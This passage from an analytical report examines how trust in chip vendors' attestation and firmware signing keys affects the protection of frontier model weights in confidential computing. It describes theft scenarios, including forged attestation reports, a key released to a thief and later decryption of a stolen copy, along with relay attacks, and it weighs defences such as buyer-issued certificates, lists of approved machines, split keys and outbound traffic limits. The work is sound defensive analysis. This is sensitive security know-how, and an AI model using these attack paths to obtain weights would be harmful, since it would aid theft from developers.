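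O'Gara's team also discusses stronger controls, such as chips that stop working in prohibited places or run only with a valid licence. Whoever operated these controls could shut down a developer's servers. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. That would not by itself stop a vendor from adding such a mechanism voluntarily or another law from requiring one.

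The industry's main public objection was technical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

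NVIDIA has since started requiring some tracking itself. On 30 November 2026, it said that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out GPUs would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool lets NVIDIA verify the identity and location of GPUs during US government inspections and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA also plans to inspect some sites in person, but has not said what happens to customers who refuse.

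A developer that rents GPUs from one of these companies should find out where the tool runs. If it has to run inside the confidential virtual machine to reach the GPU, it would put more NVIDIA software next to the decrypted weights.

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to tell the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If the Commerce Department chose a firmware mechanism, chip vendors would have to sign code that served the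 government's purposes as well as their customers', and most customers would have no way to check what else that code could do.

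## What a vendor failure would mean for frontier model weights

A failure at a chip vendor would rarely be enough by itself for an attacker to steal a frontier model. Someone who can forge an attestation report still needs a copy of the encrypted weights, and someone who can sign firmware needs access to a server that has decrypted them. But a developer that trusts attestation to protect the model key may keep encrypted copies in places with weaker security, and an attacker who stole one of those copies could use a forged report to get the key and decrypt it.

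### How published security plans treat the chip vendor

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, is a guide to running a model in TEEs on another company's computers. It names three parties: the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and a service provider, usually a cloud company. It does not list the chip vendor as a party, and says the service provider "must guarantee that the hardware-based root of trust is not compromised". Amazon could give that guarantee for Nitro, its own TEE technology and the source of many of the guide's examples, but a cloud company that rents out servers with Intel, AMD or NVIDIA chips cannot, because it does not control those vendors' root keys.

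Elsewhere in the guide, Pattern Labs and Anthropic list attacks on a vendor's source code and theft of attestation keys as "systemic risks", which a developer inherits from the components it relies on. They say that some systemic risks may be out of scope but don't specify which. They advise developers to install patches promptly and, for models that need the highest security, to employ experts to look for undiscovered vulnerabilities. Neither measure would help much against a stolen root key, because a thief can use it without exploiting any flaw in the developer's systems.

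*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored hackers, and SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable governments. SL4 includes confidential computing "when available". According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND also wants the TEE to resist physical attacks and to generate and store the weights' encryption key itself. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP do not meet the first condition, because neither vendor promises protection against physical attacks. Keeping the key inside the TEE protects it from the developer's own administrators, but not from someone who could read the TEE through altered firmware.

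For SL5, RAND calls for strong limits on hardware providers, such as accepting hardware "only developed internally or by an extremely reliable source". A developer that buys chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA would have to decide whether these vendors count as extremely reliable, and they publish too little about how they guard their keys for the developer to tell.

Later RAND guidance is less cautious. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AMD's SEV and Intel's TDX and SGX among its off-the-shelf options but does not discuss the vendors' keys. It also repeats a claim that Intel and AMD do not make, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The claim comes from Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets.

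NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers proprietary models on rented servers. The party in it closest to a chip vendor is the "CC software provider", which NVIDIA trusts for "correct confidential-computing implementation, verifiable measurements, patching, and key-release enforcement". This role covers software such as the attestation client, but not the chip's firmware or root keys. NVIDIA leaves side channels and physical attacks out of scope. It also writes that checking evidence and releasing keys "replace direct platform trust". These steps do largely replace trust in the data-centre operator, but the evidence still depends on the companies that made the chips.

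*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers suppliers in more detail. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its threat model is an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of preparation and up to $1 billion. Under the draft, developers would negotiate security features with chip makers before the designs were final, and would arrange screening for outside personnel who develop critical hardware. If chip vendors agreed to this screening, developers would gain some of the control over personnel that they now lack.

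In a draft, Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to accept "only manufacturer-signed firmware". Developers would test a sample of chips to confirm that they reject unsigned code, but this would not detect malicious code that the manufacturer had signed. The draft describes an identity key burned into a chip as "unforgeable", although researchers have extracted a comparable secret from AMD's Milan processors.

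Developers may not be able to put stricter supplier controls in place quickly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) extends RAND's framework from model weights to the research ideas behind them. It states that protection against highly capable states could require "compartmentalized supply chains", and that some measures might need government support and years of preparation.

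### What else a thief would need

The table lists four failures and what the thief would still need to find after each one. It applies to a developer that rents servers and keeps encrypted copies of the weights in storage.

| Failure | Encrypted weights | Route to the key-release service | Machine in the data centre | Way to carry out the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misuses an attestation root key | Needed | Needed, along with a way past the identity check | Not needed | Needed for the encrypted copy |
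| Someone misuses a firmware signing key on a running server | Not needed, because the server has already decrypted them | Not needed | Needed, with the ability to install firmware | Needed for the decrypted weights |
| Someone extracts one chip's key | Needed | Needed, and the service must accept that chip | Not needed after the extraction | Needed for the encrypted copy |
| A manufacturer key leaks, and the key-release service runs on an affected ordinary server | Needed | Control of the service's own server | Needed, with the ability to change its start-up firmware | Needed for the encrypted copy |

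A leaked manufacturer key is much less useful against the model server itself, because TDX and SEV-SNP already treat start-up firmware as untrusted.

Carrying out the data is harder for the weights than for the key. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB. The time to copy it is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in bits per second

Copying 2 terabytes of model weights would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or about 185 days if hardware limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second. A 256-bit decryption key would pass through that limited connection in less than a thousandth of a second.

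Thiergart and colleagues rely on a limit on output as the last barrier around the systems that use decrypted weights. The limit would make theft by altered firmware much slower, even if nobody noticed the alteration. But it would not stop someone from sending out the key, and it does not protect an encrypted copy in ordinary cloud storage, where Pattern Labs and Anthropic say developers may keep one. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought they would not work and would seriously hinder legitimate use.

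The requirements also depend on where the developer runs the model. Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections, so a thief with a forged report could not directly reach a key-release service inside it. Malicious firmware from the vendor could still enter as an ordinary update, but it would have trouble sending data out.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe installing a model on a customer's premises as one use of confidential computing. In that case, the customer already has the machine, a copy of the encrypted weights and a legitimate connection to the key-release service. A dishonest customer who could forge an attestation report might need nothing else to decrypt the weights.

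### What the developer could notice

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the service that decrypts the weights. A false chip would leave an entry in this log, which the developer might find by comparing the key releases with the servers it had started. If the thief used a key extracted from another company's processor, the chip's identifier might also be unfamiliar, provided the attestation report included one.

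A thief with the attestation root key could choose which server identifier to present. If the thief copied one from the developer's own fleet, the log would show a known server requesting the we decryption key twice, which also happens when a server restarts. To detect the theft, the developer would need an independent record of when each server had restarted.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service that releases the key offline until a server needs it. A thief's forged request would then fail unless it arrived during a planned start, when an extra request is easier to notice because the developer knows how many to expect.

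Altered firmware on a running server is harder to detect because it does not need to make a request. An unplanned restart or an unusual amount of outgoing traffic might reveal it. But the data-centre operator runs the systems that record these events and could hide them if it took part in the theft. Intel's TDX module can also be updated live, so there might be no restart.

If someone misused a manufacturer's key on the key-release server, a changed firmware hash could reveal the misuse, but a developer that checks only the servers it rents would miss it.

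### A forged report without the weights

Suppose a thief has extracted the attestation key of a genuine Intel server, as Chuang's team did with TEE.fail, and has stolen credentials that pass the key-release service's identity check. The thief does not have a copy of the encrypted weights.

The thief's report must contain the hash of the developer's approved virtual machine. The hash may not be hard to obtain, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the image loaded into the TEE is normally not secret. The image only loads and runs the model, and should contain none of the developer's secrets.

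The thief sends the forged report with a genuine one from a rented NVIDIA GPU. Both reports pass the service's checks, and it prepares to release the model key.

What the thief receives depends on how the developer encrypted the weights. In the simplest design, the service holds the decryption key and sends it. The thief then has the key but not the encrypted weights, and cannot recover the weights from the key alone.

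Many systems use two keys instead, a method called envelope encryption:

encrypted weights = encrypt(data key, weights)

wrapped key = encrypt(service key, data key)

The service does not release the second key. To decrypt the weights, a server sends the service the wrapped key and gets back the data key. A thief with a forged report therefore still needs the wrapped key to get the data key. But the wrapped key is tiny, and the developer may well store it next to the encrypted weights, so the thief could steal it without copying the whole model.

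Later, the thief obtains an encrypted copy of the weights from a backup or a badly protected storage account. The thief can decrypt it on any computer, without a TEE or further contact with the developer. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the developer encrypts the model's architecture along with its weights, so the thief gets both. Running the model would be cheap compared with training it. RAND estimated in 2024 that producing 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, cost less than half a cent.

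The developer could have prevented this if it had noticed the false key release before the second theft. It could then have encrypted the weights with a new key and deleted every old copy, so the stolen key would not have decrypted anything the thief could still steal.

A thief might instead steal the encrypted weights first and wait for a way to decrypt them ("harvest now, decrypt later"). Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention better code-breaking, quantum computers and a later break-in at the key service as possible ways, and a vendor failure would be another. Encrypting the developer's remaining copies with a new key would not protect the stolen one. The developer would have to destroy the old key before the thief could obtain it from the key service with a forged attestation report. It should therefore treat the theft of an encrypted copy as urgent, even if every server still appears secure.

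### Fleets with several kinds of chip

A developer that runs the same model on several vendors' chips relies on all of them, because a thief needs only one decrypted copy. Suppose that each vendor has the same chance, p, of failing in a given year, and that their failures are unrelated. For n vendors:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each vendor had a 2% chance of failing in a given year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and failures were independent, the chance that at least one of three vendors would fail that year would be 5.9%. A second vendor reduces the risk only when a thief has to defeat both. Thiergart and colleagues require this for network connections between sites, where data has to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers. Under the same assumptions, the chance that both suppliers fail in the same year would be 0.04%. For AI chips,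 Thiergart and colleagues ask for a variety of suppliers where feasible, but do not require two vendors to protect the same copy of the weights.

Even a server with one kind of GPU normally depends on two vendors. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the main processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code.

The calculation also overstates how independent vendors are, since the DDRop attack showed that Intel and AMD share a weakness in their memory encryption. A mixed fleet takes more work to run securely, because the developer has to track firmware versions, certificates and revocation lists for each vendor, and a mistake in any of them could let a fake machine pass attestation.

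A mixed fleet helps most after the developer learns of a failure. The developer can stop sending keys to one vendor's servers and keep the model running on the others. With a single vendor, it would have to shut down the service or keep using hardware it no longer trusted.

Some cloud companies use hardware of their own design for confidential virtual machines, as Gloria Z notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026). This removes an outside vendor, but the same company then controls both the chip's signing keys and the data centre, so attestation gives the developer less protection from that company.

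### How much the vendor risk matters

The newsletter writer elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that confidential computing leaves far fewer components to trust. RAND's experts disagreed about much of what SL4 and SL5 should contain but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, RAND described the technology as not yet ready for production use.

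Defenders can also argue that a thief would usually have easier options than attacking a chip vendor. In one example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a thief takes over the developer's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes the rule for releasing the key and decrypts the weights, all without forging an attestation report. RAND cites leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, and nothing suggests that either involved a chip vendor's keys. But this argument weakens as a developer improves its own security, because closing the easier routes makes an attack on its vendors comparatively more attractive.

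Vendors have a strong reason not to knowingly sign malicious firmware, because a scandal would risk their business with every customer that relies on their attestation. Fear of scandal would do less to deter a thief who had copied a key, or an employee working secretly for a foreign government.

The cost of an attack may not be much protection. In RAND's discussion of widely used software, finding a serious flaw is expensive, but a well-funded group can then use it against many targets at little extra cost, although each use risks revealing the flaw. Similarly, an attacker could justify spending far more on a vendor's root key than one developer's model was worth, because the same key could be used against the vendor's other customers. The risk of discovery would encourage the attacker to save the key for the most valuable targets, which would probably include frontier model weights.

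In a post, Gloria Z treats trust in the vendors as the hardest part of TEEs to accept. Anyone who has a chip's key, or the power to certify one, can forge reports, so Gloria Z calls trust in the vendors' custody of keys "as load-bearing as anything else". Gloria Z lists this among the problems with no settled solution, but describes TEE security issues in general as "numerous and fixable" and encourages more work on them. The post came out of a fellowship run by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, but does not necessarily represent the institute's view.

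Gloria Z discusses international AI treaties, under which a government might use TEEs to prove that its data centres follow the rules. That government would control the machines and might have influence over the chip vendor, so inspectors from other countries would have good reason to reject a system that relied only on one country's vendors. An American developer protecting its weights from foreign thieves is in an easier position, since its own government has less reason to attack it through a chip vendor. A developer elsewhere that worried about American espionage would face a problem closer to the treaty case.

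The age of the hardware also matters, because parts of a chip cannot be changed after manufacture while attacks on it keep improving, as happened with AMD's Milan processors. Models also fall behind commercially as they age, so a thief who breaks an old processor gains most if the developer's key-release service still sends that processor the keys to new models. But an outdated model could still help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon.

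RAND recommends four independent layers of security for SL4 and eight for SL5, so that a single failure does not expose the weights. Altered firmware from one vendor could defeat memory encryption, attestation and key release together, so a developer should count these three as one layer. The developer should then ask whether the remaining layers would still protect the weights if that vendor failed.

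## Ways to depend less on a single vendor

A developer cannot yet run a large model on rented chips without trusting the companies that designed them, but it can reduce what a thief gains by stealing those companies' keys. Most measures make it harder to pass off a fake chip as an approved one. Fewer help against altered firmware that carries the vendor's signature, because that firmware runs on machines the developer has approved.

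### Certificates issued by the buyer

A vendor normally certifies each device's identity key at the factory, and verifiers check that certificate against the vendor's root key. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, has drafted a scheme in which the buyer adds its own certificate when the device arrives. This certificate traces back to a root key the buyer holds, so a verifier can rely on that root instead of the vendor's. Engineers from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom contributed to the draft.

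The buyer still has to trust the vendor's root key on the day it issues its own certificate for a device, because the vendor's certificate is the buyer's main evidence that the device is genuine. Someone who steals the vendor's root key a year later can certify any number of fake chips, but none of those chips will have a certificate from the buyer.

The draft also closes a gap in how a device requests a certificate. Under the existing standard, the device signs the request only with the key that needs the certificate. This proves that the sender has the key, but not which device sent the request. In the new version, the device also signs with a key that already has a certificate, and includes a nonce from the buyer.

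Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that holds its identity keys and starts its firmware, can give a buyer further protection. A chip with Caliptra has a secret from the factory and a separate set of fuses that the buyer can fill with a random value. One of its identity keys depends on both, so someone who copied the factory secret before delivery cannot calculate it. The buyer gets this protection by certifying this key. AMD's Milan processors offer no such protection against a previous owner who extracted the root secret.

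The buyer's certificate does much less against bad firmware. It confirms which device holds a key, and a genuine device keeps its key when the operator installs altered firmware that the vendor has signed. Some identity keys are a partial exception because they also depend on a hash of the first firmware the chip loads. If that firmware changes, the key changes too, and the buyer's certificate no longer matches. The buyer would notice an unexpected change, but would have to issue a new certificate after every legitimate update to that firmware, without knowing whether the vendor's new version was trustworthy. The Open Compute Project warns that the old certificate becomes valid again if the old firmware returns, so a buyer who wants to reject that firmware permanently must revoke the certificate.

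Several parties can certify the same device under this scheme, so an AI developer that rents a server could issue its own certificate alongside the operator's. But the draft leaves revocation to other standards, and its section on confidential computing is still empty.

According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*, the ConnectX-9 network adapter already lets customers load their own certificate chains into separate slots from NVIDIA's. NVIDIA does not allow this on the external root-of-trust chips in its network equipment. Neither product processes model weights, so a developer would need the same option on its GPUs and main processors.

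### Lists of approved machines

With today's Intel and AMD processors, a developer can keep a list of chip identifiers and refuse attestation reports from any other chip. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) turns such a list into certificates. The organisation that runs the machines takes each processor's identifier from a valid attestation report or vendor certificate, then uses its own key to sign a certificate containing that identifier. A verifier later makes the usual checks and compares the identifier in the new report with the one in the organisation's certificate.

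In addition to verifying the vendor's attestation, an organisation can check that the server's identifier is one it has approved. This stops an attacker who takes a key from a server elsewhere, as in TEE.fail, because the vendor's certificate ties the stolen key to that server's identifier. The organisation can also withdraw its approval as soon as it sells a machine or suspects a break-in, without waiting for Intel or AMD to revoke anything. In Sakurai's tests, the additional check took about five milliseconds.

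However, the verifier still gets the identifier from vendor-certified evidence, so someone with the vendor's attestation root key could certify a fake chip under an approved machine's identifier. The Open Compute Project's scheme avoids this by certifying the device's key instead of its identifier. Sakurai rejected that option because attestation keys change with every firmware update, so the organisation would have to keep issuing new certificates. A developer that wants protection from a stolen root key should therefore record the keys as well, despite the extra work.

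Other schemes differ in who approves a machine and how.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Processors | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs it | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype, tested on Arm only in emulation |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner or someone acting for it | Intel only | No built-in way to revoke an endorsement |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a cloud provider | AMD only | Identifies the provider, not the machine |
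| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data-centre operator, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines | Depends on the TPM as well |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Any with a chip identifier | Costly checks, such as witnesses visiting the machine |

Intel's scheme, in which the server's owner rather than Intel signs the endorsement, is the closest to general use. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods because verifiers have no standard way to learn that an owner has withdrawn an endorsement, but Intel's software defaults to five years. A developer that kept this default could keep accepting a server long after its owner had sold it. Intel has started to release the necessary tools. The first version of its generator extracts machine identifiers from certificates and quotes, according to Benny_Intel's post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*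 on Intel's forum.

An approved identifier does not prove where a machine is today, so the organisation has to record which building each server is in, control who can enter, and revoke the approval when a server leaves. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach an approved machine, so the scheme does not protect against a technician who installs a DDRop board inside the data centre.

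### Why the service must know which machine it reached

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that a connection can end at the wrong machine even when nobody has stolen a vendor's key. The problem is in attested TLS, which adds attestation to TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. An ordinary TLS server presents a certificate for its name, so the client knows which server it has reached. The paper found that Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard replaced this certificate with attestation evidence.

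The attestation evidence shows that a genuine TEE is running the expected software, but many servers can fit that description. An attacker on the network can divert the connection to another server running the same software, and the client will accept it. If that server is in the attacker's laboratory with an interposer on its memory bus, the attacker may be able to read whatever the client sends.

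*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes a second problem, a relay attack in which the client accepts evidence from a different machine. Fixing the first problem does not prevent it. The paper studies systems that carry out attestation during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. It uses ProVerif, a program that searches security protocols for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and all seven allow the relay attack.

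One of the seven combines a fresh nonce with the attested machine's public key. NVIDIA's key-release sequence uses the same two values, but the analysis covers only attestation during the handshake, with the server as the attested machine, so it does not show that NVIDIA's sequence is vulnerable. A developer should still check how its own key-release service makes the connection.

The relay flaw, CVE-2026-33697, is rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity and affected the confidential-computing products Cocos AI and Contrast. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* also names Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. Sardar's team recommends performing attestation after the handshake, and the software company Privasys switched to this method in September 2026. According to the team's analysis, Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable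 that month. Sardar (2026) said in an April presentation that the flaw had remained after an extensive audit by the security company Trail of Bits.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw lies in how these products tie attestation to a connection, not in the hardware's root of trust. His employer, Anjuna, sells confidential-computing software and says its own design avoids the flaw, but his distinction is correct. Better custody of keys at Intel or AMD would therefore not have prevented the attacks.

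Sakurai argues that a list of approved machines would help against both diversion and relay attacks. Diversion matters only if the connection ends at a machine that someone can attack physically, and a list would exclude such machines. A relay attack on a well-designed system requires a private key from inside the TEE, which Sakurai assumes an attacker can obtain only through a physical attack.

That assumption is optimistic. Sardar's team points out that a key can also become known because the machine generated it from poor random numbers. On some of AMD's Zen 5 processors, one source of random numbers could return values that weren't random enough while reporting success. An approved server in a guarded building could have this fault, so a developer should fix the connection protocol as well as check the machine's identity.

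### Open firmware and outside reviews

People outside a vendor need to be able to read its firmware to find out what it does. In 2023, AMD published part of the source code for its Secure Processor's firmware. According to Shen and Qin, the researcher Dohrmann then found several flaws in it, including typing errors and missing checks on input. AMD's own review had missed these flaws, though outside readers can find mistakes of this kind quickly.

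The release left important parts closed. Shen and Qin still had to reverse-engineer Milan's compiled boot code before extracting the root secret. AMD also had not published the microcode check affected by EntrySign.

Vendors can instead give selected outsiders private access to their code. Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration* explains that Google has reviewed AMD's and Intel's code this way, partly because its cloud depends on hardware it does not own.

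| Report published | Code under review | Problems found |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Firmware of the Secure Processor in AMD's Milan chips | 19 vulnerabilities |
| 2023 | Intel TDX 1.0, before its release | 10 confirmed vulnerabilities |
| 2026 | Intel's TDX module 1.5, mainly two new features | 5 vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses or suggestions |

Forshaw (2022) announced the AMD review. The reviewers had access to AMD's source code, according to *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* (Tom's Hardware). For the first Intel review, Google Project Zero (2023) and Google's cloud staff worked with Intel's engineers on code that customers did not yet have, so Intel could fix problems before they reached a data centre.

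The latest review, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), covered code that moves a running confidential virtual machine to another server and code that runs one virtual machine inside another. The team read the code by hand and used its own bug-finding tools and AI models, including Gemini, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. Intel has patched all five vulnerabilities the review found. The worst was in the migration code, and Google's researchers said it would have let an untrusted operator "completely compromise the security guarantees of TDX", quoted in CRN's *Intel*.

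Together, these reviews removed 34 vulnerabilities that a hostile operator might otherwise have found, but they did not find everything. Google examined Milan's Secure Processor in detail, yet four years later Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from the same generation. A review also covers only the code that the vendor provides at the time, so it would not detect a back door that an insider later added to a signed update. None of the three reviews covered NVIDIA's GPU firmware, where an AI developer most needs a review.

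Reproducible builds would make source code much more useful for catching malicious updates, because an altered version's hash wouldn't match that of any build from the published source. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Finds Flaws in Intel TDX After Nine-Month Audit*, Google said in 2023 that it was supporting Intel's effort to make the TDX firmware public and verifiably buildable. Comparing hashes works only if the attestation report contains a hash of the firmware, but AMD's reports identify the Secure Processor's firmware by version number. The developer would also have to trust the vendor's code that calculates the hash.

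Caliptra lets outsiders inspect the design of a chip's root of trust. But a buyer cannot easily confirm that the silicon it received matches the published design, and the vendor still writes and signs the rest of the firmware, so the buyer still depends on the vendor.

Vendors would have to change their practices to allow wider access. *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* (Egan, 2025) says that hardware vendors and cloud companies are developing security protocols for AI chips with little input from other security experts. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts et al., 2026) cites policy work, including recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies, which holds that confidential virtual machines can be independently verified only if their firmware is open source. A developer can ask for open-source firmware when it chooses a supplier, but only the vendor can publish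 the code.

### Chips designed by the developer or its cloud provider

Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, and Apple runs some of its AI services on servers with its own processors. Whether using such chips makes a developer less dependent on a single vendor depends on who owns the model.

A company that runs its own model on chips it designs puts the signing keys under its existing personnel controls, such as vetting and two-person approval. But it also takes on work that chip vendors have done for years, and it could make the same mistakes. It still needs an outside factory to make the chips, and if its servers use Intel or AMD main processors, it still depends on those vendors' firmware.

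A developer that rents Google's or Amazon's chips only shifts its trust from NVIDIA to a company that also controls the data centre. If the developer already has to trust that company completely, it may still prefer this arrangement because it no longer has to trust NVIDIA as well.

A chip that is never sold and never leaves the company's data centres would be harder for attackers to test. The attacks on Milan, Gemini Lake and Xeon processors were possible partly because anyone could buy the hardware and test it at home. But independent researchers would also find the chip harder to test, so the company might go for years without learning of a flaw.

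Only a few companies can afford to design competitive AI chips, and a new design takes years. Most developers can choose between existing suppliers now, but they cannot take control of the attestation root keys.

### Approval from two vendors

A second vendor helps only if a thief has to defeat both. If each vendor has an illustrative 1% chance of failing in a given year, and their failures are independent:

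chance that at least one fails = 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

chance that both fail = 0.01² = 0.01%

The second figure is about 200 times smaller. To benefit from it, a developer could split the key that decrypts the weights into two shares:

model key = share A XOR share B

The developer can split the key into two shares by choosing a random number as share A and calculating share B so that the two combine to give the key. The developer could then give one share to each of two key-release services, one running on Intel processors and the other on AMD processors. A thief who broke into one service through its vendor's firmware would get only one share, which reveals nothing about the key by itself.

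This protects the key while the two services store it, but a server that runs the model must collect both shares and decrypt the weights. The main processor and the GPU then both handle the weights in plaintext, and altered firmware from either chip's vendor could copy them. The yearly risk therefore stays near 1.99%, no matter how many services approve the release.

If the GPU decrypted the weights itself and did not depend on the main processor for protection, the figure could fall to about 1%, but the developer would then rely entirely on NVIDIA. A developer could also split the model's layers between two vendors' GPUs, so that one failure exposed only part of the weights. That would complicate the system and probably slow it down. Part of a frontier model might also still be worth stealing.

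Requiring an attestation report from each chip does not end dependence on a single vendor, because TEE.fail got past NVIDIA's check with only a stolen Intel key.

Pairing a chip vendor with a data-centre operator works better for detecting fake machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which ties a confidential virtual machine's attestation report to evidence from an operator-certified TPM in the same machine. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes this as combining two roots of trust, the chip manufacturer's and the operator's. A thief with a forged Intel quote would also have to defeat the operator's part of the check.

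Sakurai objects that the TPM has weaknesses of its own and is slow, taking about 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce its evidence. The weaknesses matter, but the delay is unimportant because the key is released when a server starts. The larger limitation is that the operator's approval does not protect against altered firmware on a genuine server, and it gives little protection if the operator is the thief.

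The assumption of independence is also doubtful, as DDRop showed for Intel and AMD. A government or a capable hacking group could target several vendors in one campaign. If a single event has a 0.1% chance of breaking both vendors in a given year, and each vendor's total annual risk remains 1%, the chance that both fail in a year rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event. A developer should therefore look for a second vendor whose weaknesses differ from the first's.

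### Network limits and contracts

Limiting outgoing traffic is one of the few measures that slow theft through altered firmware, whichever vendor signed it. Developers can set such limits now, although a decryption key is small enough to be sent out without exceeding them.

The equipment that enforces the limit should not come from the GPU's vendor. NVIDIA also makes network adapters and switches, and a developer that used them to enforce the limit could lose both protections through a single failure at NVIDIA. In a rented data centre, the operator usually runs the network, so the developer must either trust the operator to keep the limit in place or obtain the right to install and inspect its own equipment.

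Contracts can also cover things that attestation cannot show. Similarly, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security told The Register, in remarks quoted by Sardar and colleagues, that confidential computing does not remove a customer's dependence on other services, such as identity and key management. A developer could ask a chip vendor to state how many people must approve a firmware release, let an independent auditor inspect the rooms and hardware that hold the vendor's keys, and report a suspected theft within a fixed number of hours. Prompt notice would be especially useful because the developer could stop releasing keys to that vendor's machines before the thief requested any.

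Such promises are hard to check. Thijsman and colleagues write that verifying and auditing compliance with data-sharing agreements between organisations is difficult and costly. An auditor who visits once a year sees only the procedures followed that day. The vendor can report only the thefts it discovers, and a secret government order might forbid it from reporting anything. Even if the vendor paid compensation, a stolen model would no longer be secret.

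Developers also need enough bargaining power to get these terms. Google, a very large customer, obtained source code and months of engineers' time from AMD and Intel. The biggest AI developers may negotiate something similar with NVIDIA, but smaller ones will probably have to rely on whatever the vendors and their largest customers publish.
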